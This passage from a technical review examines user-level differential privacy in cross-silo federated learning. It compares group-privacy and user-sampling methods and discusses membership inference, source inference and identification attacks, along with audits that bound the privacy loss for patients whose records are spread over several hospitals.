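The group method's noise was too small, although the results seem to favour it. Z was usually 3, and the noise protected any three records in a silo over the whole run. After a fifth of the data was set aside for validation, an average FEMNIST writer had about seven records in each silo. Only a few of these are in any one batch, but the run uses all seven. For such a writer, the estimated ε at a single silo is about 10 instead of 4. In the Shakespeare data, the average user has over 200 records per silo, so the calculated noise gives practically no protection.

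HiGradAvgDP does set its noise to account for the fact that a person with k records is up to k times as likely to be in a batch as a single record. Marathe and colleagues attribute its poor accuracy to this higher sampling rate, which raised the noise by about a factor of ten on FEMNIST and about ten times more than that on Shakespeare. LocalGroupDP used the lower sampling rate of a single record, so the comparison doesn't show that group privacy loses less accuracy. Both methods also trained for too many rounds to meet the privacy target across all 16 silos, as described earlier.

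Even with the right sampling rate, LocalGroupDP would have another flaw. If one person has three records in a batch and nobody else has more than two, removing her lowers Z from 3 to 2, and the silo adds less noise. In a model with thousands of parameters, an observer can easily estimate the amount of noise and learn something about whether she is in the batch. Fixing the group size before training avoids this.

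The method also did worse when Marathe and colleagues spread people's FEMNIST records very unevenly over the silos. The average Z rose from 3 to 6 and test accuracy fell below 50%. HiGradAvgDP was less accurate overall, but its accuracy fell less until the distribution became extremely uneven.

### Sampling people instead of records

HiGradAvgDP needs so much noise because it samples individual records but has to protect everything a person contributes. If a silo samples people instead, it can choose how often each person takes part, and someone with hundreds of records is no more likely to be in a batch than someone with one.

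*How to DP-fy Your Data* describes a method that limits each user's influence directly when training on a single dataset, by sampling users and clipping one gradient per user. For the same amount of computation, this often works better than capping the number of records per user and running ordinary DP-SGD. The advantage is largest when data differ a lot between users, the target ε is small and there is plenty of computing power.

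This seems to conflict with the poor results of ULDP-AVG on users with different digits. Local training probably explains the difference. ULDP-AVG trains a model on one user's data for several passes before averaging, whereas this method takes only one gradient per user from the shared model. A federation with very different patients might therefore do better with a method closer to ULDP-SGD, despite the extra rounds.

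The guide also warns that limiting each user's influence directly takes engineering work, because the training program has to carry user identifiers through the whole data pipeline, build batches by user and change how it clips gradients. Capping records works with ordinary training software.

### Can more records per user reduce the noise?

The methods so far add the same noise whether a patient has two records or two hundred. But a patient's average gradient becomes more stable as she has more records. If all patients' data came from the same distribution, patients with many records would have similar averages, and replacing one patient would change little.

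*Optimal User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization and Mean Estimation with Heavy Tails* (2026) uses this kind of agreement. The algorithm computes each user's average gradient and privately tests whether most of these gradients are within a distance τ of each other. If they are, it sets a common centre using only the users whose gradients are close to many others, then clips the gradients around that centre instead of zero.

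The proof has to show that one user cannot move the centre far. Every selected user is within 2τ of more than half of all users, so any two selected users share at least one neighbour and are at most 4τ apart. Replacing one user's data does not change this, because each selected user still has more than half of all users as unchanged neighbours.

For hospitals, the approach has two obstacles. It compares all users' gradients with each other, which would require either a trusted server or a resource-intensive cryptographic protocol. The test also fails if patients differ too much, as they often do in medical data. ULDP-AVG still has a valid guarantee in that case, though it may be less accurate.

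### Who was first?

Marathe and colleagues wrote in 2022 that theirs was the first study of subject-level privacy in federated learning. A year later, Kato and colleagues wrote that theirs was the first framework to provide user-level privacy effectively when a person's records may be in several silos. Kato and colleagues do not cite the earlier preprint.

The claims are compatible if read narrowly, because Marathe and colleagues defined the guarantee for federations but did not meet it in their experiments.

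## How exposed are users who have only record-level protection?

A patient with 32 admissions may have a record-level ε of 2.85 but a user-level ε of about 300, a guarantee that rules out almost nothing. However, ε is an upper bound on privacy loss that holds even for the worst-case database and patient, against an attacker who knows everyone else's records. Attacks on trained models show how close a real attacker can get to that bound.

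### What an attack can prove

A successful attack puts a floor under ε. Suppose an attacker has to decide who was in the training data. Let TPR be the share of members the attacker recognises, and FPR the share of non-members the attacker wrongly takes for members. The definition of differential privacy requires TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, so

ε ≥ log((TPR − δ)/FPR).

An attack that correctly identifies half the members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members shows that ε is at least 3.9. *Canaries in the Bank* (Aketi, Ullah and Gade, 2026) applies this formula to confidence limits on these rates instead of the measured values, and also uses a matching formula for people the attack classifies as non-members.

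Such tests cannot confirm large values of ε. Even if an attacker makes no false alarms in a million trials, the confidence limits of Aketi and colleagues allow a false-alarm rate of about six in a million, so the floor cannot rise above about 12. Confirming an ε of 300 would take a false-alarm rate near e⁻³⁰⁰. A floor far below the ceiling therefore does not prove that the ceiling is too high. Poorly chosen test data or a poor guessing method lowers the floor further, as *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) points out.

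### Recognising a person without the training records

Most membership attacks test whether a model was trained on a particular record, which the attacker must already have. *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suri, Kanani and colleagues, 2022) considers a more realistic attacker, who has samples of a person's data but not the ones used in training. In this attack, called subject membership inference, the attacker tries to infer whether any silo trained on that person's data. It works if a person's records resemble each other more than they resemble other people's.

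The simpler attack runs the person's samples through the finished model and counts how many have a loss below some threshold, since a model usually has lower loss on data from people it was trained on. A second attack, which uses the model from every round and counts the rounds in which the person's total loss fell, did only slightly better.

Suri and colleagues spread half of FEMNIST's 3,500 writers over 16 silos. Each writer had about 140 images. Half of these went into training, and the attacker could sample from the rest. The attacker knew which of 100 writers were members and used them to set the attack's threshold. The attack was still strong with five known writers, but close to guessing with one.

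The table gives the results without privacy and at ε = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵. The false-alarm rates follow from the published precision and recall. Suri and colleagues call silo-level protection "User DP".

| Protection | Attack accuracy | Members recognised | False alarms | Accuracy of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 89% | 24% | 91.9% |
| Record-level | 73% | 83% | 37% | 85.1% |
| Subject-level (HiGradAvgDP) | 65% | 88% | 56% | 81.5% |
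| Silo-level | 51% | 98% | 94% | 41.0% |

If the ε = 4 guarantee had covered all of a writer's images together, and the privacy loss had been Gaussian, no attack could have been right more than about 68% of the time. The attack on the model with record-level protection was right 73% of the time, so the guarantee for single images did not extend to the people who wrote them. Subject-level protection kept the attack just below the 68% limit, though its ε may hold only within each silo, not across all 16.

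A member had about 70 training images, or four to five in each silo. If each silo met ε = 4 for single images, the upper bound for all 70 is μ ≈ 16, or ε ≈ 200. The formula above converts the attack's error rates into a lower bound on ε of 1.3. Assuming a Gaussian loss raises the lower bound to about 5.5, which places the member's actual ε between 5.5 and 200. A better attack could only raise the lower bound.

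The 73% accuracy also overstates the risk if members are rare. Half the writers in the test were members. If only 1% of the people an attacker checked were in the data, about 2% of those flagged as members would actually be members.

The attack worked about as well on the federated model as on one trained on pooled data, and better than on models the silos trained alone. A silo can therefore join a federation without weakening its record-level guarantee, but the people in its data may still become easier to recognise. On lines from Shakespeare's plays, the attack was right only 50% or 51% of the time and revealed nothing, even though the model had no privacy protection (ε was infinite). That model predicted the next letter, and the plays' characters use letters in much the same way.

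### Which silo holds her data?

Learning that a patient is in the records of a federation's psychiatric hospital may matter more than learning only that she is somewhere in the federation. *Subject Data Auditing via Source Inference Attack in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Li, Arazzi and colleagues, 2024) attempts source inference, which means finding the silos that hold a given person's data.

The attacker is the server, which sees each silo's model separately after the first round. The server has three quarters of the person's data and trains 20 models, half of them with her data. It records how the inner layers of these models respond to more of her samples, then trains a classifier to tell which models were trained with her data. It applies this classifier to the silos' models to infer which silos held her data. Five of the ten did, so random guessing would be right half the time.

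Without privacy, the main version of the attack averaged 50% on FEMNIST, 64% on Shakespeare and 89% on synthetic data built from clearly distinct people. Li and colleagues then attacked ten people per dataset with and without protection:

| Data | ε, about | Record-level: without → with | Subject-level: without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 31 | 56% → 58% | 61% → 48% |
| Shakespeare | 15 | 62% → 58% | 73% → 68% |
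| Synthetic | 22 | 88% → 54% | 89% → 53% |

The figures give little support to Li and colleagues' conclusion that subject-level protection is the stronger defence. Each figure is based on only ten people and ten silos, and the two unprotected results for Shakespeare already differ by 11 points. The only large drop is on the synthetic data, where both kinds of protection did equally well. The unprotected models there had memorised their training data but were no better than chance on new data.

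The setting also favoured the attacker because the person's data made up half the data in every silo that held any of it. When that share fell to 10%, the attack performed close to guessing on both real datasets, and one patient's share of a hospital's admissions is usually far below 1%. Secure aggregation would prevent this attack.

### Audits from 2026

More recent tests use better attacks or many more models. In a 2025 exercise run by NIST, the US standards institute, attackers had to decide which of four silos, if any, had trained on each of 73 soybean records. They could query every silo's model, and one silo colluded with them. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (Bertoli, 2026) combined seven attacks with the model's loss and assigned 53% of the records correctly without differential privacy, 38% at ε = 200 and 25% at ε = 10, compared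 with about 26% for random assignment.

At ε = 200, the attack also recognised 4 of 13 members of one silo with at most one false alarm among 103 other records. This gives a floor of about 3.5 on ε, though the sample is very small. The guarantees were for records, and the result shows that an ε in the hundreds can leave a real leak even when only one record needs protection. The models were easy to attack because they were trained on few plants, with over 125,000 gene variants per plant, and made 100 passes over the data. A silo might still choose ε = 200 for the sake of accuracy. In Bertoli's simulations of ordinary federated training, accuracy was at best about 85% at ε = 200 and between 16% and 47% at ε = 10, compared with 93% without privacy.

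Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on patients in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*. They trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. For each patient, they compared the roughly 100 models trained on her earlier records with the roughly 100 that were not, using records from later visits that no model had trained on. In some cases, training on her earlier records shifted a predicted probability by over 70 percentage points. The shift was towards her earlier state of health, so models trained on those records were more likely to miss a new illness, a harm that requires no attacker.

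Record-level privacy reduced the effect, but even at ε = 1, a substantial share of later electrocardiograms showed a detectable shift. Knolle and colleagues then truncated the training data to each patient's latest record, a cap of one record per patient, and ran the same record-level accounting. At most two later records were affected in one dataset at any ε up to 1,000, and none in the other, which has 1.8 million patients.

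An ε of 1,000 gives no practical guarantee, so the noise can hardly explain all of this. The cap probably explains much of it, because a model trained on only one of a patient's records has less chance to learn what her records have in common. Comparing 100 models with 100 others also reveals shifts far too small for an attacker with a single model to detect. Knolle and colleagues trained on pooled data, without silos.

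Average figures understate the risk to the most exposed people. *Disparate Privacy Risks From Medical AI* (2026), an earlier patient-level audit by the same group in *Nature*, found that attacks on some patients were almost always right. According to Nature Asia, people with rare diseases and members of racial minorities were among the more exposed, and larger models leaked more.

Aketi and colleagues tested a system that does protect whole users. In Private Evolution, a server proposes synthetic texts, users' devices vote for those closest to their own data, and the server sees only a noisy count. The system guaranteed a user-level ε of 1.695. When the users' data were random strings, the audit gave a lower bound on ε of 1.11. With real data, the best attacks gave lower bounds of 0.56 for reviewers and 0.68 for tweeters. Real users were thus less exposed than the worst case, but the random-string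 result shows that the worst case was not an artefact of the proof.

None of these audits covers record-level DP-SGD when the same people appear in several silos. The 2022 test on FEMNIST still comes closest.

### How many silos does it take to identify someone?

In a membership attack, the attacker starts with a named person. Liu and Li study the reverse problem, in which the attacker has answers about an unknown person and wants to know which of n people it is. Their bound on the combined privacy loss does not establish when the attacker can identify that person.

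In this model, each person has one yes-or-no attribute at each of k silos, set by a fair coin flip, and the attacker knows everyone's attributes. Each silo publishes the target's attribute using randomised response, reporting the true value with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite value otherwise. The attacker guesses that the target is the person whose attributes best match the published answers.

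Picking one person out of n takes log n units of information. Each answer supplies at most

I₁ = log 2 + q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q), where q = 1/(1 + e^ε),

which is about ε²/8 for small ε. The attacker therefore needs on the order of k* = log n / I₁ silos, or roughly 8 log n / ε². Well below k*, Liu and Li prove that every method usually fails. Their proof that the attack succeeds starts at about 2k*, and in simulations with up to 2,000 people it was right half the time at about 1.5k*.

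For n = 10,000 patients and ε = 1, each silo gives a false answer with probability 27%, so I₁ = 0.111. Since log 10,000 = 9.21, k* is 83, and the attacker should be right half the time with around 125 silos. With 20 silos, the proof guarantees that any attacker is wrong at least 65% of the time.

| ε per silo | I₁ | k* for 10,000 people | Attack right half the time at about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.030 | 304 | 460 silos |
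| 1 | 0.111 | 83 | 125 silos |
| 2 | 0.328 | 28 | 42 silos |

Population size affects k* much less than ε does. At ε = 1, increasing the population from 10,000 to a million patients raises k* only from 83 to 125.

Liu and Li conclude that silos have to coordinate, because no set of independent randomised responses can prevent identification once k is large enough. Their argument holds for a fixed ε, but a federation that will never have more than 100 silos can agree beforehand on an ε of about 0.9, which puts k* for 10,000 people just above 100.

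The model differs greatly from federated training. It allows one record per person in each silo, and every silo answers once, independently of the others. The tests are all synthetic. Most importantly, each answer concerns one person, while a DP-SGD update combines the gradients of a whole batch and so doesn't correspond to a single patient who could be identified.

Liu and Li estimate that with Gaussian noise, the attacker would need about 24 times as many silos as with randomised response at the same ε, or over 1,700 in the example. Much of that factor comes from a loose formula for the noise. With the smallest noise that gives ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵, the attacker would need about 1,000 silos. Liu and Li leave a test on DP-SGD to future work.

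### Two outputs that say nothing alone

In the two-silo construction, only a comparison of the silos' outputs reveals the secret. This could happen in a drug trial if hospital A randomly chooses which of two pills contains the drug and hospital B records which pill the patient took. The secret would be whether the patient took the drug.

Both hospitals publish their entry by randomised response. The comparison is right if both told the truth or both lied, which has probability

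(1 − q)² + q² = ½ + ½ · tanh²(ε/2).

The 61% given earlier for ε = 1 falls to 53% at ε = 0.5 and rises to 96% at ε = 4. The leak shrinks quickly as ε decreases because, for small ε, the information in the pair is proportional to ε⁴, whereas the information in a single informative answer is proportional to ε². Strong noise in each silo therefore works well against this kind of leak.

Weak noise does not. Medical records rarely fit together this neatly, but a user-level audit still has to examine all the silos' outputs together.

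### What this implies for 2 to 100 silos

Judging by the PCORnet data, few patients have records in more than three silos, even in a federation of 100. Three yes-or-no answers can divide 10,000 patients into at most eight groups, even without noise. Nearly all patients are therefore very unlikely to be identified in Liu and Li's sense, unless silos release much more detailed information about individual patients.

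Confirming that a known patient is in the data is much easier, because the attacker chooses between two possibilities instead of 10,000. In the earlier example, five noisy counts with μ = 1 each gave the attacker 87% accuracy. The number of records and how recognisable they are matter more here than the number of silos. A patient with one ordinary admission at each of two hospitals still has a reasonable guarantee, but a patient with forty admissions for a rare disease has practically none, and attacks also work best on this kind of patient.

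A federation can measure part of this risk. It can leave out a random set of patients in every silo, train as usual, and test whether an attacker who has patients' later records can tell those left out from those used in training. The hospitals must agree on whom to leave out, for instance by using a keyed hash of a shared identifier. The results should show how many patients the attack recognises at a very low false-alarm rate, with a separate figure for those with many records. The *Nature* audit's researchers want developers to assess the risk to individual patients before releasing a model (Technical University of Munich, 2026). Finding a leak is a good reason to lower the cap or add noise, but the test can rule out only the attacks that were tried.
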